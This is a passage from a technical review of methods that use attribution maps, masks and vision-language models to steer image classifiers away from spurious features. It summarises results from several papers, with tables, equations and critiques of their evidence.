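3. GroundedSAM outlines the remaining concepts in each of the 1,500 fine-tuning images, and the combined outlines form the mask.
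4. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers computes the model's attribution map.
5. Fine-tuning pulls the map towards the mask while a consistency loss protects the model's accuracy.

With $\Phi_p$ as the attribution at patch *p*, scaled between 0 and 1, *S* as the set of patches inside the mask and $\bar S$ as the rest, the relevance loss is

$$L_{\text{align}}=-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p\;-\;\frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

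A background patch with an attribution of 0.9 contributes −log 0.1 = 2.3 to the second sum, while one with an attribution of 0.1 contributes only 0.1. The consistency loss is −log *f*, where *f* is the probability that the model assigns to its top class. The total loss is 0.8 times the relevance loss plus 0.2 times the consistency loss. Because the consistency loss uses the model's prediction instead of the true label, it also reinforces the model's mistakes. Even so, in a test on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, accuracy on ImageNet-A was higher with the consistency loss (24.1%) than with true labels (21.4%).

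Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned on only half of the ImageNet classes so they could check whether the other half improved too. The table gives the average change in accuracy for four models in percentage points, based on their results by class. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Test images | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
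|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ObjectNet | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.4 | +0.8 |

On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, classes not used in fine-tuning improved slightly more than the others. The model seems to have learned to rely less on surroundings in general, rather than just memorising where to look for features such as a beak.

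That raises the question of whether the concepts matter. Elisha and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with plain object outlines and the same loss. These are the accuracies for ViT-B in that comparison:

| Mask | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| Object outline | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| Concepts | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |

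Object outlines alone produced about 80% of the gain on ImageNet-A and 90% of the gain on ObjectNet. The concepts had their clearest advantage on ordinary images, where they raised accuracy slightly while object outlines lowered it.

Even the small advantage on ImageNet-A is doubtful, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In the comparison of loss terms, the full method with concepts scores 24.1% on ImageNet-A with the same network, no better than object outlines do here. After fine-tuning, the same network scores 48.5% on ImageNet-R in the main results but 36.7% in the comparison of masks. Elisha and colleagues do not explain these gaps, so only differences within a single table are reasonably reliable.

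Elisha and colleagues describe where the method fails. GPT-4o-mini occasionally proposes concepts that nobody could outline, such as "aggressive behaviour" for a lion, and GroundedSAM often misses parts that fill less than 2% of the image. In specialised fields such as medical imaging, the language model's vocabulary may be imprecise or incomplete, so they recommend concept lists from experts instead.

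### LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) introduces LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment (LVLM-VA), which uses a large vision-language model (LVLM) to correct a small classifier. The paper tests the method mainly on medical images. A person first writes a short description of each class. The description of malignant skin lesions, for example, includes asymmetry, irregular borders and several distinct colours. The LVLM then judges the regions that the classifier already relies on, rather than searching the image for these features.

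The program starts by selecting the training images on which the classifier is most confident, meaning those whose output has the lowest entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over the classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. This method assumes that spurious features are easy to learn and make the classifier confident. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the images selected this way contained a hospital tag, compared with 25% of randomly selected ones.

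Next, the program computes an attribution map Φ for each selected image, discards the negative values and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

$$q_i=\frac{\max(\Phi_i,0)}{\sum_k\max(\Phi_k,0)}$$

It then groups this attribution by position. It fits *J* bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the pixel positions $z_i$, counting each pixel in proportion to $q_i$:

$$\max_{w,\,c,\,V}\ \sum_i q_i\,\log\Big(\sum_{j} w_j\; g(z_i;\,c_j,V_j)\Big)$$

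Here *g* is the Gaussian density. Each distribution has a centre $c_j$, a shape $V_j$ and a weight $w_j$, which ends up equal to the share of positive attribution that the distribution accounts for. Each pixel belongs to the cluster that most probably produced it. The medical experiments used seven clusters.

An LVLM called the critic receives the image, the cluster map, an overlay of the two, the correct label and the class description. It describes what each cluster covers and whether that is relevant to the class. A language model called the judge then labels each cluster relevant or irrelevant based on this description, using a few worked examples. The irrelevant clusters form the correction mask, and the classifier trains further with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. GPT-4o served as both critic and judge in the main experiments.

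Clustering the attribution worked better than outlining objects. Clustering raised worst-group accuracy on the knee X-rays by 16 points. Outlines from a general segmentation program raised it by only 11, because the program often put the tag and parts of the knee in one segment.

### Results on knees and skin

The knee dataset has 1,000 training X-rays, and the task is to detect osteoarthritis. Koebler and colleagues added an "L" or "R" tag to 50% of the healthy knees but 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The skin dataset has 1,800 benign and 1,800 malignant lesions from ISIC. Half of the benign images show a coloured patch, compared with ten of the malignant ones. In both test sets, the spurious feature is equally common in the two classes. The table gives averages over seven runs, and average accuracy weights the four groups equally.

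| Method | Knee, average | Knee, worst group | Skin, average | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| LVLM-VA | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |
| Subsampling by group | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 57.1% | 2.6% | 68.7% | 17.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 56.9% | 4.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |

LVLM-VA was the only method that clearly raised worst-group accuracy without lowering the average. Subsampling had the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but its average accuracy dropped sharply. On the knee images, its average was no better than random guessing, which would also score about 50% on the worst group. The skin dataset was a hard test for subsampling because only ten malignant images show a patch, which leaves it 40 of the 3,600 images. Having so few of these images may also have hurt DFR, which needs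 a balanced set to refit the last layer.

The results for LVLM-VA are modest in absolute terms, and neither corrected classifier is accurate enough for a hospital to use. The knee classifier still misjudged four in five X-rays in its worst group, and the skin classifier misjudged more than half of the images in its worst group.

The method also received more human help than a description of each class. The critic's instructions identify the coloured patches and the L and R markers as spurious. Someone had therefore already found these features, which is also necessary before assigning group labels. LVLM-VA saves the work of tagging or marking each image, but these experiments don't show that it can discover an unknown spurious feature.

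Using a better critic improved the classifier. The table from Koebler and colleagues compares three models on the knee X-rays, with prices from November 2025.

| Critic and judge | Price per million input tokens | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | 100% | 20 points |

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o at half the price, but the gains for both models vary by 6 to 9 points between runs. The meaning of verdict accuracy is also unclear. In the main text, it is the share of clusters flagged as spurious that contain part of the tag, but in the supplement it is the share of clusters containing part of the tag that the models flag. Under the second definition, a model could score 100% by flagging everything.

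Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical images to check the process. The participants agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases and with its reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, they said the classifier's attribution maps matched their expectations better after the correction. This is good evidence that the verdicts look sensible to an informed person, but weaker evidence that they are medically correct, which radiologists and dermatologists would need to assess.

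In the knee images, GPT-4o could not identify which parts of the joint matter, so it flagged only the tags. In the skin images, it flagged everything outside the lesion. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that core and spurious features are not always clearly distinct or in separate places, and that experts may recognise a disease by intuition without being able to describe how.

### Spurious habits in the guiding model

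The main objection to all of these methods is that vision-language models also learn from data full of spurious correlations. If the guiding model relies on water to recognise a waterbird, its masks could lead the classifier to rely on water too. Such errors would not average out over many images, because they would all be biased in the same direction.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in five models. For each object, GPT-4 listed things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and a detector ranked photographs by how clearly each cue was present. The researchers then asked each model whether the object was in the picture. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO photographs, including results they added later for Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026.

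| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model missed more objects when the usual cue was absent, and reported more nonexistent objects when it was present. Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue with the largest effect for each object and model, so these figures describe strong cues rather than typical ones and can't be used to rank the models.

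Part of the problem arises in the network that processes the image, before any language is involved. A simple classifier trained on that network's features showed a gap of about 6 points, similar to the gap for the full Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt did not close the gap in recognition for any of the three models tested, though it reduced false reports of objects.

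For a harder test, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 in which they could trace the error to a spurious feature. In one type of error, a model mistakes a person walking with ski poles for a skier. Fifteen models scored between 15% and 38% on these questions, below the 41% expected from guessing, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o scored low because the questions were selected from its errors, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the selection, also scored only 27%, compared with 79% on ordinary questions.

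Warning models about spurious features was more useful here. When Yang and colleagues told models to describe possible spurious features before answering, and not to rely on them, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16% to 42% and that of a small Qwen model from 38% to 52%. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on generated images of some spurious correlations raised its accuracy on others it had not seen from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by 14%.

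The objection is therefore sound, but these tests probably overstate the danger for guidance. They measure whether a model can tell if an object is present or what is happening, whereas a guiding model is usually given the label and only has to find the object. It also works on training images, most of which show the object in its usual setting, where recognition is best. Neither test measures how often a mask spreads from the object to the cue beside it, which would matter most. Petryk and colleagues may have reduced this risk by prompting CLIP with "a bird", since "a waterbird" could have drawn the map towards the water.

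### What people still supply

The four methods leave different decisions to people:

| Method | People supply | Models or programs supply |
|---|---|---|
| GALS | A phrase that names the core feature | A map for each image |
| RobustViT with automatic outlines | The rule that the main object is what matters | An outline of the object |
| Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning | Class names | Concepts for each class and their outlines |
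| LVLM-VA | Class descriptions, the name of the spurious feature and example verdicts | A verdict on each region the classifier relies on |

Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning requires the least human input, but the concepts it uses may include spurious features. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts can include helpful context, such as water for recognising a duck, but in Waterbirds, water is the spurious feature. Whether water is a reliable clue depends on where people will use the classifier, which a language model cannot determine from the class names alone. Elisha and colleagues tested their method on variants of ImageNet and on synthetic images that vary an object's position, size and rotation, but not on a dataset built around a known spurious feature, where a concept like "water" could do harm.

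## Does correcting the attribution map correct the model?

Attribution penalties work by changing a model's attribution map, whether a person or a vision-language model supplies the mask. An input-gradient map shows how the model's score responds to small changes to one image. A penalty can therefore flatten the score around every training image while the model still relies on the background.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let *a* be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *b* be the share of water in the background, from 0 (all land) to 1 (all water). Suppose a model predicts "waterbird" whenever this score is positive:

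$$s = a + 4\,(3b^2-2b^3) - 2$$

The gradient with respect to *b* is 24*b*(1 − *b*), which is zero at both *b* = 0 and *b* = 1. If every training background is either all land or all water, the map highlights only the bird and the attribution penalty is zero. But a waterbird on land scores −1 and a landbird on water scores 1, so the model misclassifies both.

This map would also pass the usual check of comparing it with a human mask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, warns that such comparisons confuse plausibility (whether a map highlights what people expect) with faithfulness (whether it highlights what the model uses).

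### Why gradient penalties need a smooth model

Heo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network and two features, horizontal and vertical position, of which only the first was relevant. They trained the network with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues but no penalty on large weights. The gradient penalty made the boundary between the classes nearly vertical close to each training point, but the boundary curved elsewhere, so moving a point up or down could still change the prediction. Adding a strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary.

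Their Theorem 1 concerns Gaussian process regression with a relevant feature $x_1$ and an irrelevant one $x_2$. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the values at the training points, using a measure of how similar two points are:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\theta_i^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far one has to move along feature *i* before the function can change much. Heo and colleagues treat the length scales as unknown and give each $1/\theta_i^2$ a Gamma distribution with mean α/β. A small α/β therefore makes the length scales long and the function smooth.

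To imitate the gradient penalty, they add one observation per training point, namely that the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is exactly zero there. By Theorem 1, increasing $x_2$ by δ then changes the fitted function *f* by at least

$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\ \ge\ \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

where Θ means "of the order of". The important factor is α/β. Even with a zero gradient at every training point, the function becomes insensitive to $x_2$ only if it is very smooth. Ideally one would smooth it along $x_2$ alone, but a deep network has no separate smoothness setting for each feature. A general penalty on large weights also limits how sharply the network can respond to the core feature.

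The proof relies on an approximation that holds when δ is much smaller than the distance to every training point, so the result is better evidence of how the change depends on smoothness than of the change's exact size.

Heo and colleagues also give a result for a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x+c_j)$. Suppose its gradients at the irrelevant pixels are zero on every training image. Changing those pixels by Δ can still change the output by an amount of the order of

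$$\big(\|v\|^2+\|w\|^2\big)\,\|\Delta\|$$

A hidden unit that is inactive on a training image adds nothing to the gradient there, but it can become active when the background changes. Small weights limit this effect, so the penalty again depends on smoothing.

### Perturbation training

Heo and colleagues propose changing the irrelevant pixels during training and requiring the same answer. With *M* equal to 1 at relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, they minimise

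$$\sum_n\left\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\gamma\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+(1-M_n)\odot\xi),\,y_n\big)\right\}$$

Here ξ is the change to the image, κ is the most that any pixel value may change, and γ is the weight of the second term. The objective contains no attribution map. In the bird example, κ has to be large enough for ξ to reach the other background, because moving *b* from 0 to 0.1 changes the score by only 0.11, while moving *b* from 0 to 1 changes the score by 4.

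Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues test three substitutes:

- The average version adds random noise to the irrelevant pixels and averages the loss over several samples. Singla and colleagues' training with noise outside the core region is of this kind.
- The worst-case version searches for a damaging change. It takes seven gradient steps that increase the loss, and after each step it brings the change back within the limit κ.
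- The certified version calculates an upper limit on the loss. It replaces each irrelevant pixel with the interval of values it could take, then works out the resulting interval at each layer.

For example, suppose a waterbird image gives scores of 2 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird", and that changes to the background could move the first score anywhere from 1 to 3 and the second anywhere from 0 to 2. The certified version trains on the least favourable combination, which is 1 for "waterbird" and 2 for "landbird". The probability of the correct class is then 0.27, compared with 0.73 for the unaltered image. This limit can be too pessimistic, because there may be no single background that produces both extremes. The intervals widen from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend this version only for small networks.

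Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for perturbation training, again for a Gaussian process. An input counts as covered if the trained model has a loss below a small threshold there. Let *C* be the greatest distance, measured along $x_2$, between any possible input and the nearest covered one. Then

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\ \le\ 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

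where $\delta_{\max}$ is the greatest distance along $x_2$ from any input to its nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the function's largest value. Better perturbation training lowers *C*, which tightens the limit without any extra smoothing. If the loss is low everywhere, *C* is zero. The theorem doesn't show how small *C* becomes in practice, which depends on how well the training searches the possible changes.

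That search becomes harder as the number of irrelevant pixels grows. Proposition 1 shows this for linear regression with the average version. Suppose *D* irrelevant features each equal the target exactly, while the one relevant feature equals the target plus noise with variance 1/*K*. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to every irrelevant feature. The fitted weights are

$$w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ for each},\qquad w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K}$$

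With *K* = 10, the relevant feature gets half the total weight when there are ten irrelevant features, but only 1% when there are 1,000. The added noise makes each irrelevant feature unreliable, but it largely cancels out when the model averages many of them. The proposition covers only the average version. For the worst-case and certified versions, Heo and colleagues argue more informally that a large space of possible changes makes the maximum hard to estimate. They therefore also combine perturbation training with the gradient penalty.

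### Results on four datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets and relative core sensitivity (RCS) on a subset of Salient ImageNet. RCS rises as a model relies more on core features, and its maximum here is 100.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC | Salient ImageNet (RCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
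| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | – |
| Average perturbation | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| Worst-case perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| Certified perturbation | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – |
| Worst-case and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |
| Certified and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – |

On Decoy-MNIST, the combined methods did about twice as well as either part alone. The gradients may explain why. With the gradient penalty alone, the median gradient on the decoy half of the image was tiny (0.0023) but still 26% of the gradient on the digit half. The penalty had also suppressed the model's response to the digit. With certified perturbation training alone, the median gradient on the decoy half was much larger (6.7) but only 5% of the gradient on the digit half. When the two were combined, the gradient penalty removed what remained of the response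 to the decoy.

The result held across a range of penalty strengths. Combined with worst-case perturbation, gradient penalties with strengths from 0.1 to 1.5 gave worst-group accuracies of 93.0% to 95.8%. Adding worst-case perturbation also helped other attribution penalties, raising accuracy from 17.6% to 62.1% for a penalty based on integrated gradients and from 10.0% to 64.2% for CDEP. In a small vision transformer, a penalty on the attention map left worst-group accuracy at 8.1%, while worst-case perturbation alone raised it to 37.4%.

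The plant task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, and the spurious feature is the nutrient solution behind the leaf. Heo and colleagues had no images from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of the test images with one average colour. This test favours any method that reduces the network's reliance on the background. They also tested the networks with background noise. Under the strongest noise, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for standard training, 34.8% for the gradient penalty and 50.8% for the penalty combined with worst-case perturbation.

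The gains on the ISIC skin photographs were smaller and came partly from the model predicting cancer less often. Combining worst-case perturbation with the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 55.9% to 69.6% on non-cancerous images without a patch, but lowered it from 79.6% to 70.4% on cancerous images.

In a more direct test on ISIC, the networks still relied on the patches. Heo and colleagues took non-cancerous images with a patch and painted over the patch in its average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with worst-case perturbation, from 98.5% to 81.6% with certified perturbation, and from 99.6% to 82.5% when they added the gradient penalty to the certified version. The accuracies after painting vary by 10 to 17 points between runs. They give no figure for standard training, so we can't tell from this test how far reliance on the patches had fallen.

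For Salient ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network on six classes with about 600 images in total. The gradient penalty raised RCS by less than 5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining the penalty with worst-case perturbation raised RCS by 17 points and kept accuracy at 94.6%.

On ISIC, worst-case perturbation training took 4.9 times as long as standard training, and the certified version took 2.2 times as long. Training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long, or 7 times when combined with worst-case perturbation.

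### How much of the effect comes from smoothing

Later experiments by Ghitu and colleagues, whose R4 penalty covers a neighbourhood around each image, support the argument about smoothing. They compared several methods on a version of Decoy-MNIST with a small grey square in the corner, varying both the penalty on large weights and the share of training images with masks. For the older methods, accuracy fell quickly when the weight penalty moved away from its tuned value but hardly changed when the share of images with masks varied. They suspect that the weight penalty may have contributed more than the masks in earlier work, or was at least indispensable. The pattern was weaker on skin images with an added coloured patch, where using fewer masks lowered accuracy slightly.

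They also measured how stable the gradients were. For each irrelevant pixel, they calculated upper and lower limits on the gradient over all permitted changes to the irrelevant pixels, then averaged the gap between these limits. On the plant images, the gap was 4,011 with standard training, 4,520 with the original gradient penalty and 89 with the version of R4 that uses an upper limit. The original penalty therefore made the gradients no more stable around the training images. The calculated limits can be much wider than the true range, and the figure for R4 is low partly because that version directly reduces these limits in training.

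Combining methods gave a large benefit only on Heo and colleagues' Decoy-MNIST, where the spurious feature fills half of the image. On the version with small squares, Ghitu and colleagues obtained 85.4% with the gradient penalty, 83.7% with certified perturbation and 88.1% with both. Heo and colleagues had made their version harder because all the methods performed about equally well on an earlier one.

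### Better maps and better generalisation on X-rays

Viviano and colleagues tested whether correcting the map and improving generalisation go together. They compared standard training with five methods that use a mask:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image, but tests the network on whole images.
- ActDiff, which they introduced, shows the network both the whole image and the shuffled version, and penalises the difference between its internal representations of the two.
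- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these representations apart, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.
- The last two are gradient penalties: GradMask and the original version from Ross and colleagues.

ActDiff adds the following term to the ordinary loss, where $o(x)$ is the representation near the end of the network and $\tilde{x}$ is the image with shuffled surroundings:

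$$\lambda\,\big\|o(\tilde{x})-o(x)\big\|_2$$

On the artificial images of crosses, where a box in the corner was the spurious feature, models with better maps also tended to generalise better. Masked training was an exception. It generalised well, but its map still highlighted the box, which the network had never seen in training. The two gradient penalties kept the network from relying on the box, but training with them was unstable and never reached the best performance.

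The other two tasks used real chest X-rays. One was to detect an enlarged heart in images from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, while in the test set 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differed visibly. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the spurious feature was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The beam's direction had a 90% link to pneumonia in training, which was again reversed in the test set. Boxes marked the signs of pneumonia.

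The table gives averages over ten runs. Overlap is 1 when the input-gradient map matches the mask perfectly. The "no link" columns show results for networks trained and tested on data where the spurious feature did not predict the disease.

| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Heart: AUC, no link | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
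| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 although its map did not improve. Its overlap also fell for maps based on integrated gradients and on hiding parts of the image. GradMask had the best overlap, but it raised AUC only from 0.20 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The starting AUC was far below 0.5, which shows that the network was relying on the reversed link. GradMask seems to have removed much of that reliance without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

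On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the map and the AUC, but their AUC gains were about as large as the spread between runs. Masked training had the highest AUC, but its overlap was no better than that of standard training. Across individual runs of all the methods, Viviano and colleagues found that overlap and AUC were positively related for the crosses but not for either X-ray task.

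Several methods made the model worse when there was no spurious link to correct. ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task, where results varied widely between runs, and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia task. Masked training reduced pneumonia detection to chance level. The two gradient penalties barely lowered performance on either task, but the original one also did not help when there was a spurious link.

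Viviano and colleagues suggest that a filter learned from pixels inside the mask can also respond to pixels outside it. Spurious features can also lie inside the mask. The direction of the X-ray beam changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a box around the lungs cannot separate signs of disease from the effects of beam direction. The researchers caution that they used small medical datasets with large distribution shifts, and that their results do not rule out a relationship between good maps and good generalisation elsewhere. They also chose settings using validation images in which the spurious correlation was reversed, as in the test set, and developers would not normally have such images.

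### Behaviour and maps measured separately

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* is the most direct recent test, measuring the effect of guidance on a model's predictions separately from its effect on the model's attribution maps. Its images show clothing pasted onto photographs. The spurious feature is a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image, and it matches the clothing class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. At test time the match is random.

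Dembinsky and colleagues compared four additions to the training loss, all of which use the outline of the clothing as the mask. Two constrain the input-gradient map, one by penalising attribution outside the outline and the other by rewarding similarity between the map and the outline. The remaining two change the image. One trains the network to classify the clothing on a plain background, and the other trains it to make uncertain predictions when the clothing is hidden.

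Constraining the map increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone improved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. These gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the strength of each addition by its accuracy on the randomised test images.

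To see what the networks relied on, they tested them on images with only the clothing and on images with only the spurious feature. The difference in accuracy is

$$\Phi=A_{\text{clothing only}}-A_{\text{spurious feature only}}$$

and a negative value means that the spurious feature alone gives better predictions than the clothing. Training on the clothing alone raised this difference most consistently, especially for corner squares and for backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time. Constraining the map had smaller and less regular effects. Every method struggled with the tint, because it also covers the clothing and masking cannot remove it.

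They also tested the faithfulness of the maps by altering pixels step by step, either from the highest attribution down or from the lowest up. At step *i*, $M_i$ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after the highest-ranked pixels are altered, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. The score is the sum of the differences $L_i-M_i$, each multiplied by the cube of the share of steps that remained when that step began, so early steps count most. A faithful map scores highly because altering its highest-ranked pixels soon changes the prediction, while altering its lowest-ranked ones does not.

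When the corner squares matched the class 95% of the time, combining all four additions improved accuracy, increased reliance on the clothing and moved the maps towards it, but made the maps less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues infer that guidance had changed the maps more than it changed the model's behaviour. A standard network's map can be highly faithful when it highlights the square, because the network uses the square.

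The experiment used artificial images and constrained only input-gradient maps in training, so it does not show that every attribution penalty has so little effect on behaviour. Rao and colleagues' guided networks did partly change their predictions when the marks on the same images were reversed.

### Finding a spurious feature that nobody has named

Attribution maps are also used in this field to discover what a model relies on, so that people know what to mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the feature if adding it to images changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time.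 For a normal network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time.

The researchers compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When a network relied on the tag and the tag was in the image, the similarity between its map and an ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the dataset and the type of map. So the maps could confirm that a network relied on a visible feature someone already suspected, but they did not reliably reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

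The maps also produced false positives. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to normal networks, the maps' similarity to the ideal map of the tag was still 0.41 to 0.81. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it.

To imitate a search for an unknown feature, they compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the tag. Three of the four types of map differed between the networks, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. But someone inspecting a single network has no normal version to compare it with, and a different-looking map of an untagged image would not show that tags were the cause.

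Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). People who weren't warned about spurious features gave a classifier that relied on one a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of the three types of explanation tested. Explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who were warned and saw scores for named concepts, including the spurious feature. It remained at 3 among people who were warned and saw attribution maps.

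*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the spurious feature is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be able to detect the feature.

Human guidance does not always require this kind of detection. Marking the bird as relevant excludes every spurious feature outside its outline, even unnoticed ones. Masks that mark only a known spurious feature, like those for the ISIC patches, do not exclude the ones nobody has noticed.

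## Is it the human knowledge in the annotation that helps?

An attribution penalty can raise accuracy even if the masks contain no useful information. Any extra term in the training loss makes the labels harder to fit, and a model that fits its training data less closely may also rely less on features that predict the label only in that data. Researchers can separate this side effect from the value of the annotations by scrambling the annotations and keeping the same loss. When Srivastava and colleagues did this with written annotations, the gain disappeared, but in the best-known test with maps over images, the gain remained.

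### Random maps in visual question answering

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studies visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about a photograph. Such models often answer from the question alone. If most training questions about the colour of bananas have the answer "yellow", a model can answer "yellow" without using the photograph. In the VQA-CPv2 dataset, the mix of answers to each type of question differs between training and test, so this shortcut fails.

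The researchers examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that are meant to make a model use the relevant part of the image. Their model receives each image as a list of detected regions, with a vector $v_i$ describing region *i*. The sensitivity of an answer *a* to that region is the sum of the gradients of the answer's probability:

$$S(a,v_i)=\sum_k \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{ik}}$$

HINT penalises the model when its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from the ranking in human attention maps. SCR takes the important regions from people's written explanations. It penalises the model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to the most influential important one, or when that important region affects a wrong answer more than it affects the correct one.

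Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the human scores with inverted or random maps. Inverted maps gave each region 1 minus its human score, so the least relevant regions counted most. Random maps gave each region a random score between 0 and 1. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CPv2 and on VQAv2, a dataset where the mix of answers is the same in training and test.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
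|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random maps | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human explanations | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted scores | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random scores | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Penalty without annotation | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

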